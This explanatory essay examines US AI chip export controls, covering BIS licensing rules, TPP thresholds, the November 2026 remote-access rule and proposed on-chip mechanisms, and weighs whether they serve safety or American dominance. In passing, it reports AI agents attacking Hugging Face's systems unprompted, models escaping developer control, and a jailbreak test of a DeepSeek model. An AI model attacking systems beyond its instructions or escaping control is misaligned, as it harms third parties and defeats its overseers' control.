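# How to tell safety-motivated AI chip controls from dominance-motivated ones

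## How US AI chip controls work and what researchers propose to add

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls that determine which foreign buyers may have the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI). A rule of November 2026 extended these controls to many arrangements under which companies rent time on chips in another firm's data centre. Some researchers propose building further controls into the chips themselves, so that a chip could report its location or stop working unless authorised. Both approaches are forms of compute governance, which means regulating AI through the chips and data centres needed to train and run it ("compute" means computing power).

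Defenders of US AI chip controls say the controls reduce the risk of catastrophe, while critics say the safety argument is a pretext for American technological dominance. A chip control is safety-motivated if its design is best explained as an attempt to prevent catastrophic harm from AI, whoever would cause it. It is dominance-motivated if its design is better explained as an attempt to keep one state or its firms ahead of others. Applying these definitions requires knowing the details of the rules, most of which are in export law.

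### Why governments regulate chips

Companies train leading AI models on thousands of specialised chips, connected in large data centres that use a lot of electricity. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares these chips with the other technical inputs to an AI model, data and algorithms. Governments struggle to restrict access to data, algorithms and finished models because anyone who has them can copy them at almost no cost and send them abroad. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects that a seller can refuse to hand over.

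Sastry and colleagues call this property excludability, and add that chips are easy to find and count. A large cluster can be detected by its size and power consumption, and an inspector can count its chips and look up the speed of each one. The supply chain is also unusually concentrated, with a few firms dominating AI chip design, fabrication, and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography that prints the finest circuit patterns. A government with influence over one of these steps can therefore affect supply far beyond its borders.

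Sastry and colleagues distinguish three ways to use influence over computing power: visibility (finding out who is building what), allocation (influencing who gets to build it) and enforcement (stopping those who break the rules). Export controls mostly work on allocation. The researchers disagree among themselves about which measures would be desirable, and they warn of threats to privacy and of power becoming concentrated. They also note that some specialised models may be dangerous yet need so little computing power that chip controls would miss them.

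### Licences, presumptions and legal reach

An export licence is a government's permission for a transaction that the law otherwise forbids. BIS's rulebook, the Export Administration Regulations, covers shipments out of the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. A seller first finds its product on a control list, where advanced AI chips are listed as 3A090 and computers containing them as 4A090. The seller then checks the destination, the buyer and the intended use. If any of these triggers a licence requirement and no exception applies, the seller must apply to BIS before shipping.

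The application's outcome depends heavily on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, BIS starts from refusal and the applicant has to overcome it, while a presumption of approval means BIS starts from consent. Case-by-case review has no fixed starting point, but in practice the phrase signals some willingness to approve. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) interprets it to mean that BIS "will be open to issuing licenses". A government can therefore loosen a control a good deal just by changing the presumption, while the chip stays on the list and still requires a licence.

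Many licence requirements apply to Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS treats Macau in much the same way, and for these purposes China includes Hong Kong. The rules also depend on ownership, so a subsidiary in Singapore falls under the restrictions on Chinese companies if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

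Factories outside the United States make many of the chips at issue. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls these chips through the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims jurisdiction over certain foreign-made goods because their makers used US technology, software or tools. If a factory in Taiwan uses American equipment to make an advanced chip, selling that chip to a buyer in China can require a US licence even if the chip never passes through the United States. The rule covers only some of the goods made with such equipment. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) describes it as a family of rules, each of which applies to a particular combination of goods, destinations, users or uses.

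The Entity List restricts exports to named companies. BIS adds a company because of a specific national-security or foreign-policy concern, and suppliers then need a licence to send that company the goods its entry covers. In October 2023 BIS listed two Chinese developers of advanced computing chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, BIS attached a foreign direct product rule to the listings, so foundries (factories that make chips to other firms' designs) needed a BIS licence to deliver finished chips to the listed companies that had designed them.

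### How BIS measures a chip

To separate an AI chip from a games console, BIS needs a number. Its main one is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × (peak multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions) × (bit length of the operation)

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Neural networks consist largely of these steps, and each counts as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. Chips process shorter numbers faster, but multiplying by the bit length roughly cancels that advantage, so a manufacturer cannot change a chip's score much by quoting its speed at a different precision.

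Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip that went on sale in 2022, performs a little under 495 trillion multiply-accumulate operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Doubling that figure and multiplying by 16 gives a TPP of 15,832, the value in the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The later H200 has faster memory but the same TPP. The newer B200 and B300 have TPPs of about 36,000 and 54,000.

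For a whole data centre, BIS uses aggregate TPP, the sum of its chips' TPP. A thousand H100s have an aggregate TPP of 15.8 million.

### The rules from October 2022 to November 2026

Before 2018, US licensing policy let firms throughout the semiconductor supply chain sell a range of products and services in China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. The present system dates from 7 October 2022, when BIS imposed licence requirements on advanced AI chips bound for China, on computers that contain them, and on equipment for making advanced chips. Two new foreign direct product rules extended the controls overseas. As reasons, BIS cited China's military modernisation, weapons design (including weapons of mass destruction) and surveillance of its own population.

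A year later BIS tightened and widened the rules. It dropped one of the 2022 criteria, the speed of a chip's connections to other chips, and added a limit on performance density, which is processing power per unit of chip area. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that without such a limit, a buyer could have combined many small uncontrolled chips to match the power of the restricted ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to some 40 countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Applications for most of the added countries had a presumption of approval. Applications for D:5 countries and Macau, and for companies headquartered there, had a presumption of denial. These changes took effect on 17 November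 2023. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need to keep their processors supplied with data.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes its terms. Eighteen allies and partners would have been exempt in most cases. Applications for many other countries would have had a presumption of approval up to a national cap, and those for the most sensitive countries a presumption of denial. Small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, would have needed no licence. The rule also covered model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model. Companies were to comply from 15 May 2025,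 but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it never did. The older controls stayed in place, though some exporters doubted this because the Diffusion Rule had moved part of the headquarters-based requirement to a different section of the regulations. BIS did not confirm that the requirement still applied until 2026, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5* (2026) reported.

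Policy towards China itself then loosened. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, then its second-best AI chip, to China in exchange for a payment to the US government. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) examines the legal basis. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into regulation on 15 January. For exports from the United States to users in China and Macau, it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, provided the exporter meets conditions on American supply, testing and customer screening. The H200 is well under the TPP limit, while AMD's competing MI325X is just under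 it at 20,919.

The change did not extend to Chinese companies abroad. An H200 bound for a Chinese firm's data centre in China could now get case-by-case review, but the same chip still faced a presumption of denial if it was going to the firm's subsidiary in Malaysia. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises licensing records that a House committee chairman released in November. The records show that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia said it had since halted H200 shipments to China.

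Chinese developers could also rent computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes remote access as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre without receiving the chips, software or technology. BIS had once advised that providing such access fell outside its regulations. In May 2025 it warned, without imposing a ban, that supplying chips to a data centre that trains models for Chinese companies could be a sign of a forbidden military or weapons use. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand meanwhile became leading importers of American AI chips. The National Law Review attributes much of that demand to data centres that served customers in China, and some of it to chips that went on to China illegally.

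The BIS rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", announced on 15 November 2026 and in effect since 19 November, closes much of this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) summarises it. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will give companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP, the equivalent of 758 H100s. BIS reviews applications case by case, and data centres that already serve such customers on this scale have 90 days to obtain a licence. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt. Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports. Other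 provisions make it harder for foreign foundries to treat chips from Chinese designers as uncontrolled. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule but keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. As written, the rule does not apply to computing power that a Chinese company rents from a data centre inside the United States.

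BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027 and may revise the text. It maintains that its 2023 rule already required a licence when a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about such past arrangements "contestable". On 23 November the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian firms to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

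### Controls inside the chip

All these rules rely on exporters to apply for licences, question their customers and file reports, and on BIS to investigate when it suspects a false answer. A hardware-enabled mechanism would move part of this work into the chip itself. The term covers any function in a chip or its firmware (the low-level software that operates it) that reports on or limits how the owner uses the chip.

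Location verification is the simplest example. In one design, the chip holds a secret cryptographic key. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within ten milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Readings from several servers narrow the area. The method can show that a chip has not gone to a distant country, but it cannot identify the building the chip is in, and it fails if somebody extracts the key and uses it to reply from somewhere else.

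Usage reporting would reveal more, because the chip or its firmware would record facts about its work, such as the amount of computing in a job or the number of chips involved, and send a summary to a regulator. Sastry and colleagues include a version of this idea, which they call privacy-preserving workload monitoring. The difficulty is letting the regulator recognise a very large training run without exposing the owner's data and code.

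An operating licence would go beyond reporting. An export licence approves a sale, and BIS has limited means of reversing that approval once the chip has been shipped. A chip with an operating licence would check at intervals for a valid digital permit and would slow down or stop if the permit had expired. Whoever held the key that signs the permits could therefore decide at each renewal which chips ran. Commercial suppliers already sell software keys that unlock hardware, and in December 2024 BIS clarified that it controls such keys along with the hardware they unlock. Operating licences as a tool of AI regulation, however, are still a proposal, which Sastry and colleagues discuss as hardware-based remote enforcement. They also describe a design that would limit the connections between chips, so that nobody could join enough of them together for a very large training run, and another that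 would require several parties to consent before a risky run could begin.

Location verification is the only one of these mechanisms close to being used. In late November 2026, Lau and colleagues report, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips. This is a company requirement, not a legal duty, and a provider might meet it through ordinary inspection or a function in the chip. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would legally require companies to verify that AI chips remain in authorised locations, according to Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). At the start of December, lawmakers were trying to attach provisions from the bill to the annual defence bill. Usage reporting and operating licences are only proposals, and none of the US rules described above makes either a condition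 of sale.

### Four tests of motive

The same licence or the same mechanism could serve safety or dominance, depending on how the controlling state (the state that writes and enforces the control) designs it. Four tests bear on which aim better explains a given design:

- The own-developer test is whether the control binds the controlling state's own AI developers as it binds foreign ones.
- The authority test is whether one state alone holds the power of enforcement, or whether others share it or check it.
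- The threshold test is whether the control applies because of a catastrophic-risk threshold, meaning a level of training compute or measured capability above which a model counts as able to cause mass harm, or because of nationality and general computing power.
- The exchange test is whether the controlling state offers access to those who accept safety commitments, and whether those commitments are what it receives in return.

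## The case for chip controls: catastrophic risk and a national lead

People defend US chip controls for different reasons. Some argue that a developer without chips cannot build a dangerous model. Others want the United States far enough ahead that its companies can slow down to make their models safe without losing the lead. Still others think staying ahead of China is worth doing for its own sake, regardless of how it affects the risks of AI. The same person may make all three arguments in one speech, but they rest on different assumptions, and one can be wrong even if the others are right.

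### Fewer developers of dangerous models

The direct argument for chip controls is that governments can keep chips from particular developers, and a developer without enough chips cannot train a model able to help a terrorist make a biological weapon, or one that escapes its developer's control. Each additional developer at the frontier is another company that might skip a safety test, and another set of model weights that someone might steal or publish.

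Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude, applies this reasoning to China in *2028* (2026). It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Chinese companies also often release their models' weights publicly, which allows users to remove any safeguards.

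Anthropic competes with these companies, and the 94% figure measures how often a model answers rather than refuses, not its ability to help someone cause mass harm. The point about published weights is stronger, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

The effect of denying chips also fades with time. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that better methods and hardware were cutting the cost of a given level of performance about fourfold each year. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today could be matched for about $63 million in two years. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the practical delay is about six months, so people should expect any worrying capability of the best American model to appear in a Chinese one after that time. Chip controls therefore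 limit who can train the newest models, but somebody has to use the delay to prepare for the spread of older ones.

This argument applies to developers of any nationality. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, an American company, attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, without being instructed to. A government worried only about careless developers would want the power to withhold chips from American ones too.

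### A lead as time to slow down

Amodei has given the fullest version of the argument that a lead is a safety measure, though he did not begin with it. In a January 2025 essay, he predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that both the United States and China would have such AI if China could obtain that many chips. Otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have it, at least for a time, and they might make their lead permanent by using AI to build better AI. He said he wanted to prevent authoritarian states from gaining military dominance while still letting them share in AI's scientific and medical benefits. He did not suggest in the essay that anyone would use the lead to slow down.

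A few weeks later ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, asked him how he squared export controls with the AI safety community's warnings about racing. He replied that the two "aren't really opposed", because his fear was of a United States and China that were evenly matched. In 2026 he and his company set out the reasoning at length, chiefly in *2028* and in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It has five steps:

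1. Developers can make powerful AI much safer if they have time. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what people intend), before models reach critical capabilities, would greatly reduce the risk of disaster.
2. A close rival takes that time away. Anthropic expects companies in a neck-and-neck race to release models sooner and test them less, and governments to put off regulation for fear of falling behind.
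3. Slowing down by more than the lead would be worse than not slowing down at all. Amodei expects Chinese developers to run risks that American companies are trying to avoid, and he expects the Chinese state to use a lead in AI to dominate democracies militarily.
4. Chip controls lengthen the lead. Anthropic thinks that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping smuggling, offshore access and distillation, in which one company trains its model on the outputs of another's.
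5. The leader spends the extra time on safety.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes the passage behind the third step and interprets it to mean that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead. On this reading, chip controls give them more time for caution by extending that lead. If American companies are seven months ahead, they can use at most seven months for caution, but extending the lead to 18 months would let them use up to 18.

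The fifth step assumes something about how the leader will behave, and a chip control does nothing to make that assumption true. The leader can spend its extra months on testing or on a still more powerful model, and having more chips makes the more powerful model easier to build. Anthropic expects an advantage in computing power to lead to better algorithms, because researchers with more chips can run more experiments. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, admits to a related tension in Anthropic's strategy: a leading company has more influence over its competitors' safety practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

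### What the leaders did with their lead in 2026

American companies were about half a year ahead throughout 2026, which gives some evidence of what they do with a lead. For most of the year they sped up. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and that this had begun at Anthropic too. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was by then winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

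By the autumn the companies were at least talking about restraint. Amodei proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators the access of an employee, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei. In November Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and outlined legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. Evaluators can check whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down only after the promise has been made, and apart from some voluntary first steps at Anthropic, the limits on pace in Amodei's plan were still proposals.

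Part of the difficulty is that the lead belongs to the country, not any one company. Anthropic's closest competitor is OpenAI, and keeping chips from China does not ease the competition between them. Amodei's plan for agreed limits is meant to solve this, but he concedes that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

President Trump refused that support. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he opposed slowing development on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said in May that keeping the lead over China was "of utmost importance" and that the administration did not want to stifle innovation (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (South China Morning Post, 2026, *US is ‘superhero’,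 China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn*). The White House did later back an accord that, according to Amodei, advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. But officials who see losing the lead as the main danger have little reason to use it up by slowing development.

Two analyses from late 2026 cast doubt on a reply that defenders could make, that half a year is too short a lead to test the premise fairly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese laboratories to cyclists riding in the leader's slipstream, because the laboratories train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, and buy the same training data later at a lower price. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have roughly six months' less new material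 to learn from, and the gap might barely change. Limiting the computing power that American companies use would shrink their lead, but less than one might expect, because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the computing power needed for the last.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, reaches a similar conclusion from the country's roughly ninefold advantage in AI computing power. If these analyses are right, the United States already has a large enough lead to slow down somewhat. They also provide the best safety argument for keeping the controls, because a country that holds back its own developers relies more heavily on its advantage in chips. One of the objections Parrack has to answer is that export controls might fail while the United States is slowing down.

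In another version of the argument, the leader never slows down and uses its lead to bargain. Anthropic thinks that talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. Lawder reports that Bessent said the American lead was why Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails at the May 2026 summit, where the two sides worked on a protocol to keep powerful models from criminals and terrorists. Bauschard fears that a very large lead could instead bring on a crisis. He cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became durable.

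### A lead as a national interest

Other defenders want the United States to keep a large technological lead, and make no claim about AI accidents. Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, gave the best-known statement of this position in a speech on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first AI chip controls. He said the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies. Now it had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible", because so many other technologies depend on advanced logic and memory chips.

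Others have since repeated his formula. Chhabra (2025), representing Anthropic before a Senate committee, used nearly the same words and called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor within American control that could let China close the gap. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* notes that Amodei echoes it in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he urges democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible".

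If AI will decide the balance of military power, a government has an obvious reason not to sell a rival the means to build it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. Someone who thinks AI systems will always do as their owners tell them can still accept this argument.

When BIS issued its rule on remote access in November 2026, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed it. In his statement, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he calls China America's "foremost enemy" and predicts that the rule will help protect America's lead in the AI race. He speaks of keeping chips out of ill-intentioned hands, but he does not mention models that escape control or any other catastrophe.

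A control designed for this purpose is dominance-motivated as defined above. Its defenders need not object to the label, since they consider the lead legitimate. The charge of using safety language as a cover applies only to people who want the lead but give safety as their reason.

People who want the United States to lead in AI can disagree about whether to sell chips to China. At a conference in September 2025, White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said that he measured success against China by market share, which favours selling American technology widely, including in China. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) contrasts his view with that of Amodei, who said at the same event that chips might be America's only remaining advantage and that the government should protect it. A national-interest argument can therefore support both the strict controls of 2022 and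 the decision to allow sales of the H200.

### How far the controls have slowed Chinese AI

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls. Researchers instead measure how far Chinese models trail American ones, or how many fewer chips China has, and argue about how much of the gap the controls caused.

On the first measure, the research organisation Epoch AI finds an average gap of about seven months. It dates models by their public release, and ChinaTalk adds about two months because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally before releasing them. 80,000 Hours reports a gap of six and a half months, based on when American models reached the scores that the best Chinese models now get on dozens of tests. In January 2025, Amodei judged that DeepSeek-V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older. He was assessing a single model, so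 the figures are not enough to establish a trend, but they give no sign that the American lead grew over the following two years.

Estimates of the difference in computing power vary more, mostly because they count different things:

- CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from a Washington think tank, projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China about 4.6 million. The ratio of three to one comes from shipment data, treats all chips alike although American ones are faster on average, and leaves out smuggled chips and foreign cloud services.
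- Parrack's figure for the two countries is about nine to one.
- The Institute for Progress (IFP), another think tank, compares leading laboratories and gets about sixteen to one, even after counting the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.
- Anthropic cites a comparison of manufacturers' plans in which Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, produces 4% as much total processing performance as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

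Based on how capabilities have risen with computing power in the past, IFP then calculates that a sixteenfold advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that Chinese companies win back about 6.5 of those months by distilling American models, based on scarce evidence such as DeepSeek's own distillation experiments. The remaining lead of about 6.5 months is close to the gap that Epoch and 80,000 Hours observe, but the distillation estimate is uncertain enough that the agreement proves little.

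The same calculation gives a rough idea of how much the controls might add to the lead. A sixteenfold American advantage is four doublings, so if every doubling counts equally, each adds 13 ÷ 4, or about three and a quarter months. If the advantage would have been eightfold without controls, the controls would have added a little over three months to the lead, before any distillation. If it would have been fourfold, they would have added six and a half months.

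Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the shortage to limited capital as well as the controls, and 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. The most direct evidence that the controls contribute comes from Chinese executives. According to Anthropic, managers at leading laboratories name the shortage of computing power as a chief constraint and blame the export controls for it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the question, and managers whose companies are behind may prefer an outside explanation, but they also know best what their companies cannot buy.

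All these figures describe leaky controls. Anthropic cites reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips, and that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models in Southeast Asian data centres. The November 2026 rule is too recent to have affected any of the estimates. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) notes that the controls may also encourage China to replace American chips altogether in the longer run. Anthropic answers that Beijing's main chip programmes began years before the controls and still leave Chinese manufacturers far behind.

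### Does the case depend on superintelligence being near?

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) argues that the value of delaying China by a few months depends on how near we are to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at every mental task. If it is only a few years away and needs chips that only the United States can supply, the commentary argues, a brief delay could give America a permanent economic and military advantage. If it is not near, the commentary says, strict controls shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese manufacturers, while Chinese companies build capable models anyway. The commentary takes this distinction from Sullivan, who wrote with Tal Feldman in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026 that controls should be as tight as the government can enforce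 if AI is accelerating towards superintelligence.

Brookings concluded in February 2026 that progress had "hit a wall" and that loosening the controls was therefore probably right. In April, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities by itself. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, with access to the model, then fixed almost 20 times their usual monthly number of security bugs. By September, Amodei was warning that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Both accounts come from a company with products to sell, but they are hard to reconcile with a plateau. Brookings' reasoning that controls should depend on whether progress has stalled can hold even if its forecast was wrong, and by that reasoning the evidence since February favours strict controls.

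The goal in that argument is American supremacy. Amodei also thinks powerful AI is near, but in his version the United States uses its lead to slow down, while in the scenario Brookings describes it hurries to build powerful AI first. Two people could therefore agree on when powerful AI will arrive and support the same chip controls, but want American companies to use the extra time in opposite ways.

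Timing also affects whether the controls can work. CSIS judges that China could already gather enough chips in one place to match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips, and might keep up as clusters grow to several hundred thousand. It expects the controls to constrain China later, when a single leading model needs millions of chips, perhaps by 2030. On that timeline, the controls would be least effective if superintelligence arrived very soon, which is when Brookings thinks they would be most justified. Amodei avoided this problem in January 2025 by predicting that such a system would arrive soon and also need millions of chips. If a few hundred thousand are enough, the controls may not stop China from building one.

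## The case that safety arguments legitimise American dominance

Critics of US chip controls often treat three claims as one. The first, about intent, is that officials talk about safety or security but really want American supremacy. The second, about use, is that researchers who sincerely fear an AI catastrophe gave the government arguments and tools, which it then used for its own purposes. The third, about effect, is that the controls make the rest of the world dependent on the United States, whatever anyone intended.

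These claims need different evidence. To show that officials are insincere, a critic needs internal records that contradict their public reasons, or decisions that make no sense if those reasons were the real ones. To show that the government used researchers, a critic needs evidence that it relied on their work and ignored the parts that did not suit it. Finding a paper that came out before a rule is not enough. The claim about effect could be true even if every official was honest, so it requires only evidence of who lost access, who gained customers or leverage, and whether the controls caused the change.

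### Did AI safety researchers supply the rationale?

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls to two sources. One is compute governance, which the essay says first became popular among people working on AI alignment. It credits early papers by the philosopher Nick Bostrom with indirectly inspiring the idea, and cites a 2018 report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin, Jack Clark (later a co-founder of Anthropic) and others. The other source is the belief in Washington that the United States could hold rivals back by controlling "choke point" technologies, which only a few suppliers can make. The essay says the two came together in 2021 and 2022, when a general worry about the misuse of advanced AI became a worry about China.

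The essay also describes how the ideas reached the government. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to the effective altruism movement, funded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington research centre. Several former CSET officials then worked on export controls in the White House and the Commerce Department. According to the essay, they strongly influenced Jake Sullivan.

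Parts of this history are less convincing than others. Neither Sullivan's September 2022 speech nor BIS's stated reasons for the controls depended on a fear that AI might escape human control. Bostrom is also an odd source for the choke-point idea, because a footnote in the essay quotes his view that a small group was more likely to make a critical algorithmic breakthrough than to gain a similar advantage by controlling most of the world's computing power.

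Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, give a different account of the origins, emphasising the work of Ben Buchanan, who called data, algorithms and compute the "AI Triad". Buchanan argued that compute gave the United States a lasting advantage because advanced chip production is so concentrated. On this account, national-security thinkers based a strategy on a finding from machine-learning research, that bigger training runs produce better models. If that is what happened, the idea was about American advantage from the start, and there was no safety programme for Washington to take over. Both accounts may be partly true. Drafts and correspondence from 2021 and 2022 could show how much each argument mattered to the officials who wrote the rules.

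Defenders can accept much of this history and still think the controls are good for safety. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Belfield, who calls the 2022 and 2023 controls "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime" for the best AI chips. On this view, a useful safety measure happened to come from a national-security office. The paper also points out a weakness in the comparison with non-proliferation: the controls rely on somebody being able to verify where chips go and how buyers use them, but provide no way to do so.

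The best evidence for the claim about use comes from what happened later. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) divides President Biden's policy on the most advanced AI into two main parts: Executive Order 14110, on the safe development of AI at home, and the chip controls, which it calls the "toothier" part. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 but kept the controls on China. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, quotes the policy that replaced the order: "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

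Biden's officials had adopted both parts and a different president dropped one of them, so although the episode looks like a government keeping what suited it, it does not show that anyone planned this in 2022. It also counts against the claim about intent, at least for the Trump administration, because that administration announced dominance as its policy instead of hiding it behind safety.

Some supporters of the controls describe their purpose in similar terms. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) judges that the Biden controls worked reasonably well. It also observes that compute governance has so far served to limit or deny American adversaries' access to advanced AI, and that people have proposed even on-chip mechanisms mainly for that purpose. It says that proponents aim to deny adversaries whole AI "ecosystems", meaning the economy-wide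 benefits of using computing power widely. Fear of catastrophe does not explain that aim very well, because most of those benefits come from ordinary commercial uses.

Researchers who want international controls try to distance themselves from US policy. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses international governance based on functions built into chips. It treats the definitions and thresholds in US export controls as a "proof of concept and starting point", and explicitly does not propose adopting them. This is a fair answer to critics who think such researchers want what the US government wants. However, the US government could still take the technology without building the international system.

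Other advocates were never used in this sense, because they wanted the same thing as the government. The Cairo Review quotes a 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" while offering to share its benefits with countries that support the coalition. It contrasts this with his 2017 warning that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Amodei now argues that a lead makes caution possible. Whether or not he is right, he has openly supported American strength.

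### Who gains power when governments regulate computing

Other critics focus on the companies and agencies that gain influence from the rules. The AI Now Institute calls the story of an AI arms race with China "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it helps them win government support and portray regulation as a threat to the national interest. The institute says opponents of regulation used this story against a federal data protection law, a 2022 package of antitrust reforms and an AI accountability bill.

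Those examples are about the race in general, but the chip controls divide the industry. The institute acknowledges that the controls close off a huge market for American hardware and have left Nvidia and Oracle "deeply unhappy". Model developers may gain when their Chinese competitors cannot buy chips, but chip sellers lose customers, so critics who say the controls serve "the industry" need to specify which part of it.

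Gupta and Reddie argue that regulators write rules about chips because they can count chips much more easily than they can measure harmful uses of AI. The companies that own the largest data centres then control much of the evidence that regulators need, and can influence which risks receive attention. Large companies can also afford the reporting, secure facilities and dealings with evaluators that such rules require, while small laboratories and university researchers often cannot.

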